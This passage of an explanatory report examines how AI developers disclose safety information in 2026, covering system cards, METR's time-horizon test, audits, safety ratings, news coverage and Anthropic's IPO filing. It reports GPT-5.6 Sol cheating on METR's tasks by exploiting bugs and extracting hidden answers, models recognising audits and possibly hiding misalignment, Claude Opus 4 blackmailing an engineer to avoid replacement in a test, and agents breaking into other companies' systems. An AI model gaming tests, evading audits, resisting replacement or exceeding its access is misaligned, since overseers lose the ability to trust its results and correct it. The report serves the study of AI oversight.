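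OpenAI has also given readers less material. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called that model's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. A long card gives critics more reasoning to challenge, as thezvi did when he objected to the Opus 5 biology tests, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

### How one scoring choice changed a result

An outside tester's published figure can depend on a choice that most readers would not think to ask about. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

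The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score its work. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

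| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The same test runs could therefore make the model look unremarkable or astonishing.

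None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. The best choice also depends on the question. An employer wants to know how much honest work the model can finish, but a security official may worry more about its skill at breaking into the test.

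METR did not consider any of its three time-horizon estimates a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This judgement may be sensible, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. Readers could see that only because METR published all three estimates and explained the choice behind them.

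### When a model recognises the test

Some tests check for bad behaviour rather than ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated behavioural audit as its most comprehensive alignment test and says that Opus 5.5 had the best result so far. Mynavi News reports that the audit used about 2,000 scenarios and that attempts to exceed set limits fell by about 85% compared with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All the attempts Anthropic found were minor, and the model reported them itself.

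An 85% fall in attempts does not show how common the attempts were, since it could be a fall from 200 to 30 or from 20 to 3. A test of 2,000 scenarios can also miss rare behaviour. Behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 scenarios would have an 82% chance of not appearing in the test, yet a model with millions of users might show it every day.

Adding more scenarios won't solve the problem if the model can tell that it is being tested. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that if models often notice audits and can hide their misalignment when they do, developers should not expect to catch a misaligned model through audits. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance before the audit that a model is misaligned. The audit never flags a well-behaved model, and it catches 90% of misaligned models that do not notice they are being audited.

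| Chance that a misaligned model notices the audit and behaves well throughout | Chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

The clean result cuts the risk by almost nine-tenths in the first row and provides no information in the last. An outsider who doesn't know which row applies cannot tell how reassuring the audit is.

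Current models show signs of this awareness. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog found signs of evaluation awareness in some of their simulated deployments. For their main case studies, they chose runs in which the model did not mention being in a test. They acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

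Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe." In addition to the audit, the company cites its experience with earlier models and with deliberately bad training processes to argue that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably limit some of the harm if it were wrong.

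Several lines of evidence help most when they would not all fail for the same reason. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were really safe, and Anthropic's evidence for that includes earlier audits. If models have been recognising audits for some time, both the current audits and the experience with earlier models are weaker evidence than they look. Evidence from ordinary use is more independent, because a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

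A very clean result can be a reason for concern. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that if later models showed far fewer problems, it might worry more that they had learned to evade detection. Opus 5.5's 85% improvement could mean that Anthropic trained a better-behaved model or one that is better at recognising audits. The first explanation seems more likely to account for most of the change, because the remaining attempts were minor and the model reported them, but the percentage alone is not enough to tell. METR thinks that ruling out the second explanation for future models would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing does not provide.

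### Models at work inside the company

Some of the most serious risks may arise before a system card appears on release day. Anthropic wrote in February that it had deployed Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. Staff used it heavily for coding and for generating data. The company considered the danger that a model used this way could tamper with safety research or with the training of later models. Such tampering could affect people who had never used the model.

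Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap because they cover all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. But the reports come out every three to six months, so outsiders cannot learn much from them about a model that staff started using last week.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that developers should disclose about internal deployment. They define internal deployment to include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use it. The usual definition is narrower and covers only models exclusively for internal use. The broader definition makes sense because a model that customers use to write emails may have far more access and far less supervision inside the company.

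Their list covers four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to the public ones, how they score on a few relevant benchmarks, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, whether they work unsupervised for seconds or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to get them to fool the monitors, and how they score on tests of evaluation awareness.
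- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it does after seeing worrying behaviour.

Facts about how a model is used would probably help outsiders most. A benchmark score can suggest that a model is able to sabotage a training run, but a figure for how much of the model's work people review would show whether anyone was likely to catch the sabotage. A developer could not plausibly claim to lack that figure.

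### Reasons to withhold and what partial disclosure can do

The security and trade-secret arguments for secrecy also apply to internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues accept that describing internal safeguards could help a misaligned model or an attacker evade them, and that figures on computing power might alert competitors to a new training run well before release. If one developer disclosed that it had moved much more of its computing power to internal research, others might feel they had to do the same. Frequent benchmark tests also cost money.

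The paper proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get summaries, while regulators or trusted outside assessors would see the sensitive material, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. Developers could publish some facts after a short delay, or give proportions instead of raw amounts. They would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. This answers most of the security objection, because an attacker gains little from knowing that experts review 80% of training changes but a lot from knowing which changes they skip.

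Summaries do not fully answer the objection that disclosure could embarrass the company. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator or assessor may still find a company's practices concerning. From the public's point of view, that possibility is a reason for disclosure, but it is also why a developer might resist sharing even a confidential version.

Because of redactions, the public still has to take parts of these reports on trust. One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell what the appendix was about. It comes between appendices on protection levels and on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. This placement suggests, but does not establish, that the appendix was redacted for security reasons. Anthropic has given assessors more than it has given the public. For example, METR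 (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6.

Access of this kind helps the public only if the assessor can publish what it concludes. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said there was an informal understanding that they were checking only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. Because OpenAI had that right, readers could not have told whether the absence of a warning about risk meant that METR had found nothing or that OpenAI had stopped it from publishing.

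## How safety ratings and news reports summarise the disclosures

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, so many people base their view of a developer's safety on a grade or a headline. Both are mostly about third-party risk and leave out most of what the developer published.

To produce a rating, an organisation draws up a list of indicators, such as whether a company has promised to pause if its safeguards fail. It collects evidence, scores each indicator, decides how much each should count, and combines the scores into a total, which is all that most readers see.

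### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 10% on a criterion if it barely mentions the subject and 75% if it covers it well with minor gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

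The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would still score only 54%, because the researchers deliberately set a standard above what AI companies had achieved.

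OpenAI's transparency score shows how little one part of a rating can affect the total. OpenAI scored 75% for promising to publish risk assessments, 75% for describing its governance, and 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies, an average of 53%. Transparency makes up 5% of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total. It therefore adds 0.53 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.7 percentage points, to OpenAI's total of 33%. Anyone who mistook the 5% for a share of the total would get 2.65 points. If OpenAI matched Anthropic's 90% for sharing information, its total would rise by about a third of a point.

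Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point, and a few small scoring changes could reverse that. The Future of Life Institute's score sheet *Risk Governance* (July 2025) gives decision-making a weight of 25% within governance and divides that equally among four criteria. Each criterion is worth about 1.6% of the total, so moving one from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) adds about 0.4 points. Three such changes in OpenAI's favour would put it first. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two levels isn't always sharp, and they publish their reasons for every score so that readers can disagree.

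A total can also stay nearly the same while its component scores change. Between the July sheet and the later study, Anthropic's governance score went from 48% to 49%. Within it, the score for naming who is responsible for each risk rose from 25% to 50%, and the score for handling incidents fell from 75% to 50%.

SaferAI scores what a company has written, so a company with careful practices and a short framework could score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a system card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one, so a developer can earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high.

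G42, an Emirati company that few people would name among the leading developers, came third. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, a fact disclosed in the study. The score need not be biased, since people who know the criteria will naturally write a document that meets them, but it suggests that a company can gain a lot by learning what the rater looks for.

Scores like these also go out of date. The study's 34% is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

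### Why the transparency average fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies reveal about their models, from the training data to the effects on the economy. Companies earn one point for each of 100 indicators on which they disclose enough. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also rated four companies for the first time, and all four scored low: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop.

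Companies also participated less in 2025. In 2024 they could submit reports containing previously unpublished information, and they disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers assembled its information themselves. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, according to Wan and colleagues, so a low score can mean either that a company withholds information or that it did not write a report.

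However, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025, although it was still one of the three highest scorers.

The index does not measure safety directly. Twelve of its 100 points concern how a company acquired its training data, which matters to copyright holders and data labellers but reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, but someone worried about catastrophic misuse would probably care more about what the largest developers are doing.

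Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. If so, publishing a ranking raises the lowest scores more than the highest.

### How a panel produces a letter grade

The most widely reported rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, released in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, although not every expert graded every area.

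The experts decide how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades within each area and then averages the six areas. Each area counts for a sixth of the total, so an indicator tends to matter more in an area with few indicators. Safety frameworks have four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an expert who weighted indicators equally within each area would give each framework indicator 4.2% of the total and each information-sharing indicator 1.7%. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, a position that a careful company might reject.

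Letter grades exaggerate small differences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 2.31, and the next edition, in July 2026, gave it 2.28. The first score rounds to a C+ and the second to a C, so the scorecard shows OpenAI's grade falling. If three experts graded each area, one of them could have caused the whole drop by marking OpenAI a third of a letter grade lower in two areas. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

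Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. But the panel criticised Anthropic and three other developers for weakening their promises to pause, and recommended that Anthropic restore its promise. The higher grade may reflect the framework's detail and its commitment to third-party audits, both of which the report praises. A reader who saw only the grade would conclude that the policy had improved and miss that the panel thought one of its most important promises had become weaker.

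The institute collected evidence until 3 June, so the July grades do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Where the raters disagree

All three organisations put Anthropic first among the five developers that they all rate. Below that, their rankings differ.

| Developer | SaferAI's study, 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
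|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Whether Google or Meta ranks higher depends on the rater. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework contains more explicit commitments to work out how a model could cause harm and to monitor it after release, while Google's relied more on discretionary wording. The Future of Life Institute also considers research and model documentation, where Google does better. A separate project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Its creator, Stein-Perlman (2025), also scored developers by subject, giving Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0% for planning for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind scored below both of them on sharing information about risks.

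Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies, which many investment funds use. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion* and found that their scores had an average correlation of only 0.54. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (raters judged the same attribute differently), 38% to scope (raters chose different attributes) and 6% to weights (raters gave attributes different importance).

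For AI developers, scope probably matters more. SaferAI reads one document per company, while the Future of Life Institute looks at topics ranging from watermarks to military contracts, so someone choosing between AI ratings should check what each one covers before comparing their weights. The rankings in the table are more alike than ESG ratings, with rank correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between the three 2025 columns, but five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

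Berg and his co-authors also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company on particular subjects. The same could happen in the AI Safety Index, because its experts know which company they are grading and choose their own weights. SaferAI's researchers also know the company names, but its fixed criteria offer some protection.

*Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. When a company publishes little, raters tend to fall back on similar assumptions, but a long report gives them more to interpret differently. The same could happen with AI developers, because a 200-page system card leaves more room than a two-page framework for both favourable and hostile readings.

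### From published text to a verdict on safety

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its evidence comes largely from the companies. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it has difficulty telling a company that communicates badly from one that has poor safety practices. It cannot grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish what they spend on this.

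Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for *Unmitigated?* and recorded which AI risks each company acknowledged. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The researchers call disclosure an imperfect proxy, since a company may manage a risk without mentioning it or mention one it doesn't manage. The study sampled companies by stock market value, so it leaves out developers that were not listed at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

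A low rating is good evidence that a developer has published little, but weaker evidence that it is dangerous. Inferring danger from a low rating is still reasonable in some cases. For example, a policy against retaliating when staff raise concerns is easy to publish, so when a rater gives zero for it, readers can fairly suspect that the policy is weak or missing. A zero for describing defences against theft is harder to interpret, because even a careful company might keep those defences secret.

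A high rating shows that a company has made detailed promises and published a lot of evidence, but not that its models are less likely to cause harm than a competitor's. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models, so it could have better safeguards than Mistral, the French developer that came last in the AI Safety Index, and still pose a greater risk to third parties.

### How ratings become news

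Journalists then summarise the ratings, and their reports on the July 2026 AI Safety Index emphasised different things. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* led with the grades and warned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on companies' weakened safety promises. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, focused on Anthropic and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran.

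Krishan's article opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. The experts had graded practices such as transparency and governance, and their highest overall grade was a C+. The name "safety index" makes his mistake an easy one, and his wording sharpened the contrast with the strike.

News reports can also contain plain errors. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, swapped two Chinese developers' positions in the index, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. This also contradicted an earlier statement in the same article, which put xAI seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek.

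### The blackmail test

The best-known news story based on a system card is from May 2025 and concerns Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. It gave the model emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

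The model often threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced. According to the system card, it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. It blackmailed the engineer more often when the emails suggested that the new system had different values. It also resorted to blackmail more often than earlier models had.

According to the card, Anthropic also designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% is therefore the rate for one extreme situation built to provoke bad behaviour. It is useful evidence that the model was able and sometimes willing to blackmail someone, but it doesn't estimate how often a customer would encounter anything similar.

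The BBC headlined its story *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. TechCrunch used *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*. Both headlines describe what the model did, but neither mentions a test, and TechCrunch's could give the impression that the model had threatened real engineers. Read in full, both articles summarised the finding fairly, explaining that the situation was fictional and that Anthropic had limited the model's choices. Someone who saw only the headlines would have missed these conditions, which are needed to interpret the percentage.

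More than a year later, Anthropic warned in its stock market prospectus that its models could exhibit behaviour "resembling blackmail", and IBTimes UK ran the headline *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Readers could not tell from the headline that Anthropic had studied the behaviour in an artificial scenario with two options. The warning may still be justified, since companies now give their models far more access to email and other systems than they did in 2025.

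### Does candour bring worse coverage than silence?

The Claude Opus 4 story supports the worry that candid developers attract bad headlines that silent ones escape, because other developers' models behaved similarly when tested. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

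For about a month, only Anthropic had headlines about a problem it shared with its competitors, because it had looked for the problem and reported it. The competitors had not necessarily hidden anything, since they may never have run such a test. Anthropic's follow-up study partly corrected the picture, but the correction had to come from a company with a competitive interest in the result.

Coverage of ratings gives a more mixed picture. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier round of SaferAI's scores and singled out Anthropic as a company that promotes its own safety but falls short. Krishan's article on the AI Safety Index likewise focused mainly on the top scorer. In both cases, a company's reputation for caution made its failings more newsworthy.

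Companies that score poorly also get bad headlines. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the December edition of the AI Safety Index under a headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for earning some of the worst grades. NDTV reported that Mistral had come last and had not answered the survey, and quoted Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, as saying that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times". Mistral objected that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were also named as companies that had not replied.

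Journalists can't write much about a test result that a developer never published, but a failing grade for poor disclosure is newsworthy. Ratings can therefore reduce the advantage a developer gains by not disclosing. They do this best for broad omissions, such as having no safety framework at all, and less well for a specific alarming result that the developer withheld, because raters don't know it exists.

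These examples are too few to establish whether candid developers fare worse overall. A fair test would compare the amount and tone of coverage between developers that published their problems and developers that had similar problems but did not publish them. It would also have to allow for Anthropic's prominence, since the press might have covered its models heavily anyway. Bad headlines also need not cause lasting damage. Eighteen months after the blackmail stories, investors bought more than $80 billion of Anthropic's shares.

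### What journalists add

Reporters also uncover things that developers have not published. Wang and Soni reported for Reuters on Anthropic's prospectus in late September 2026, about four weeks before the company filed it publicly. Investors who read the story could learn early that Anthropic saw its models' awareness of being tested as a significant limit on its ability to assess their safety.

Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main text of Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 48 pages describing the business. SpaceX had used about 38 of 277 pages for risk factors. They noted that Anthropic did not disclose in the filing how much it spent on safety research. They also cited its statement from earlier that month that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. One week may not be typical, and the figure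 leaves out the computing power Anthropic uses to serve customers. Still, it is closer to what outsiders want to know than a count of research teams.

A leaked document can differ from the final version. CBS News later reported that the risk section of the public filing was 93 pages long, so either Anthropic had added to it or the two outlets counted differently. During the four weeks in between, most readers could not check Reuters' account against the original.

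News reports can also force a developer to acknowledge an incident. Google confirmed intrusions by a Gemini model after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Once a newspaper has published such a story, the company can no longer count on outsiders not knowing, and a refusal to comment starts to look like an admission.

Reporters sometimes find that a developer does not know how its own system was used. According to Krishan, the Washington Post first reported a link between Anthropic's technology and the strike on the Iranian school, which killed around 120 girls. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about it, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that even use in the strike would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. No system card would have contained this information, since a card describes tests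 before release, not what a customer does afterwards. Journalists report on safety ratings, and raters also use journalists' reports as evidence. The Future of Life Institute's staff included the episode in the evidence for the AI Safety Index, and its panel criticised Anthropic's military work.

News coverage also brings the public warnings from departing staff, such as the one Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic in September. Wang and Soni connected it with the views of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, who put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A similar view from someone who has not left is useful, but the two men had worked at the same company and may have been persuaded by the same arguments.

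Hubinger's estimate also concerns AI in general, so it does not show how much of the danger he attributes to Anthropic's own models, or whether he thinks the company is reducing the risk or adding to it. Readers who want to compare developers would need to know both, and a short quotation in a story about a stock market listing is unlikely to include either.

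## What securities filings reveal and leave out

Securities filings cover risks to shareholders, so harm to other people belongs in them only if it could cost the company's owners money, for example through a lawsuit or a fine. Investors and the SEC can take a company to court over what it wrote in a filing.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to describe the material risks of investing in it. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI risks in company filings. Companies may be liable for material misstatements and misleading half-truths. The duty is strictest when a company first sells shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of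 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement left out a material fact that the rules required, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Item 105 does not require companies to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost, and they have good reasons not to volunteer estimates. Suppose a developer wrote that there was a 2% chance each year that one of its agents would break into another company's systems. If one did, the shareholders' lawyers would demand the calculation behind the figure, and an email in which an engineer guessed 10% would become evidence against the developer. If the developer had written only that its agents could break into other companies' systems, the lawyers would have no figure to attack. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings. The safest course for a company is therefore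 to list every risk its lawyers can think of without estimating any of them.

The SEC has tried to discourage generic risk warnings. Item 105 advises against listing risks that could apply to any company and requires a short summary if the risk section runs past 15 pages, but it doesn't cap the section's length. In earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies' warnings about cyber risk were associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to warn about cyberattacks whether or not they were especially exposed. Warnings about AI have spread even faster. In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their annual reports, and by 2025 the figure was 72%. Investors can't use a warning to choose between companies if nearly all of them give it.

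### When the risk has already happened

A filing can mislead investors by describing an event as something that "could" happen when it already has. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. Its filings had presented misuse as a possibility, although the company already knew that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Shareholders also sued, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed claims of this kind to proceed.

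The same court had ruled on a shareholder suit against Alphabet in 2021. Google had found and fixed a software flaw that exposed personal data on its social network, Google+, without telling the public. Alphabet then said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court held that shareholders could pursue a claim that these reports were misleading, even though Google had already fixed the flaw.

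The law is unsettled. Allmendinger and colleagues note that other appeals courts apply the standard more narrowly, and that the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question. In a separate case that year, the Supreme Court ruled that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though the SEC can still enforce the duty to disclose. So outside a share offering, a company that has had an embarrassing incident may be less exposed to private lawsuits if it never mentions that kind of risk than if it describes the risk as merely possible.

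AI developers have a further difficulty because much of what they know about their models' bad behaviour comes from tests. Anthropic's warning about conduct "resembling blackmail" describes something its models had done in artificial scenarios, which is more than speculation but less than a realised business risk such as a data leak. Its warning that models could gain access to third-party systems is closer to the Facebook case, because its technology had already got into other companies' systems. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that Anthropic had acknowledged this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that, in the public S-1, Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of giving AI autonomy. Citing them informs readers and makes it harder for a shareholder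 to claim later that Anthropic had treated the risk as hypothetical.

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public S-1, or 28%. They took up about 38 pages of SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%, even though they had to cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI. Page totals vary with what people count, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the whole Anthropic document at nearly 440 pages.

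Word counts allow a better comparison. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives 69,800 words for Anthropic's risk section, 50,400 for that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Quantinuum's section is almost three-quarters as long as Anthropic's, although Quantinuum does not sell a technology that its makers think might end humanity. Much of the length therefore probably reflects how lawyers now write these sections. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

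Some of Anthropic's warnings are specific. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the draft that circulated in September acknowledged the problem of evaluation awareness and said that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which may go unnoticed until after release. Both statements matter when reading a reassuring system card, because they apply to the tests the card depends on.

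Anthropic warned that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports. According to thezvi, using AI to build better AI is also the core business plan in the S-1, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Slowing down might therefore protect the public from models that nobody has properly checked, but by Anthropic's own account it could also harm shareholders by weakening the company's competitive position.

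A similar conflict affects computing power. In a passage quoted by the Associated Press, Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately if it failed to direct its computing power effectively. An investor could take this as a reason to use less computing power for safety tests, while someone worried about risks to third parties would want more used for them.

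Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident also deserves more attention than it received. Insurers have never had to write policies for AI-related risks. An insurance premium is an outsider's estimate of risk, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is too low. If no insurer will offer full cover, investors and regulators have no such estimate to compare with the developer's own account.

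### Precise about money, vague about safety

Anthropic gave exact figures for many of its business risks. Two customers, neither with a long-term contract, accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The public S-1 states that the company agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available.

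In the September draft, Anthropic did not disclose what share of its budget goes to safety, so a reader can't tell whether it is 1% or 10%. The company called safety work "resource-intensive", described its returns as unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, Hindustan Times reports. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, a large sum but a modest one compared with its commitments for computing power, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion.

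Anthropic may have had innocent reasons for leaving safety spending out of the filing. Safety work overlaps with ordinary engineering, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and accountants have no standard way to divide the cost. But Anthropic had already published an estimate of the share of its research computing that went to safety during one week in July. It could have included a similar estimate in the filing and explained the calculation, though it would then have been liable for the number.

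### Candour or understatement?

Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told the Associated Press that a company listing in the United States has to set out its risks very clearly, and called this level of transparency one of the great things about American markets. He was praising the rules more than Anthropic, which had little choice about following them.

Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, was more interested in what the warnings meant for growth, telling the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question was "what 'model misbehavior' means for whether or not they can scale". David Hsu, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, objected that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He considered this a governance problem with consequences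 for society rather than an ordinary technology risk.

thezvi thought that the S-1 plays the danger down. He wrote that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most problems with its models' goals as ordinary engineering trouble, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also thought it understated how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

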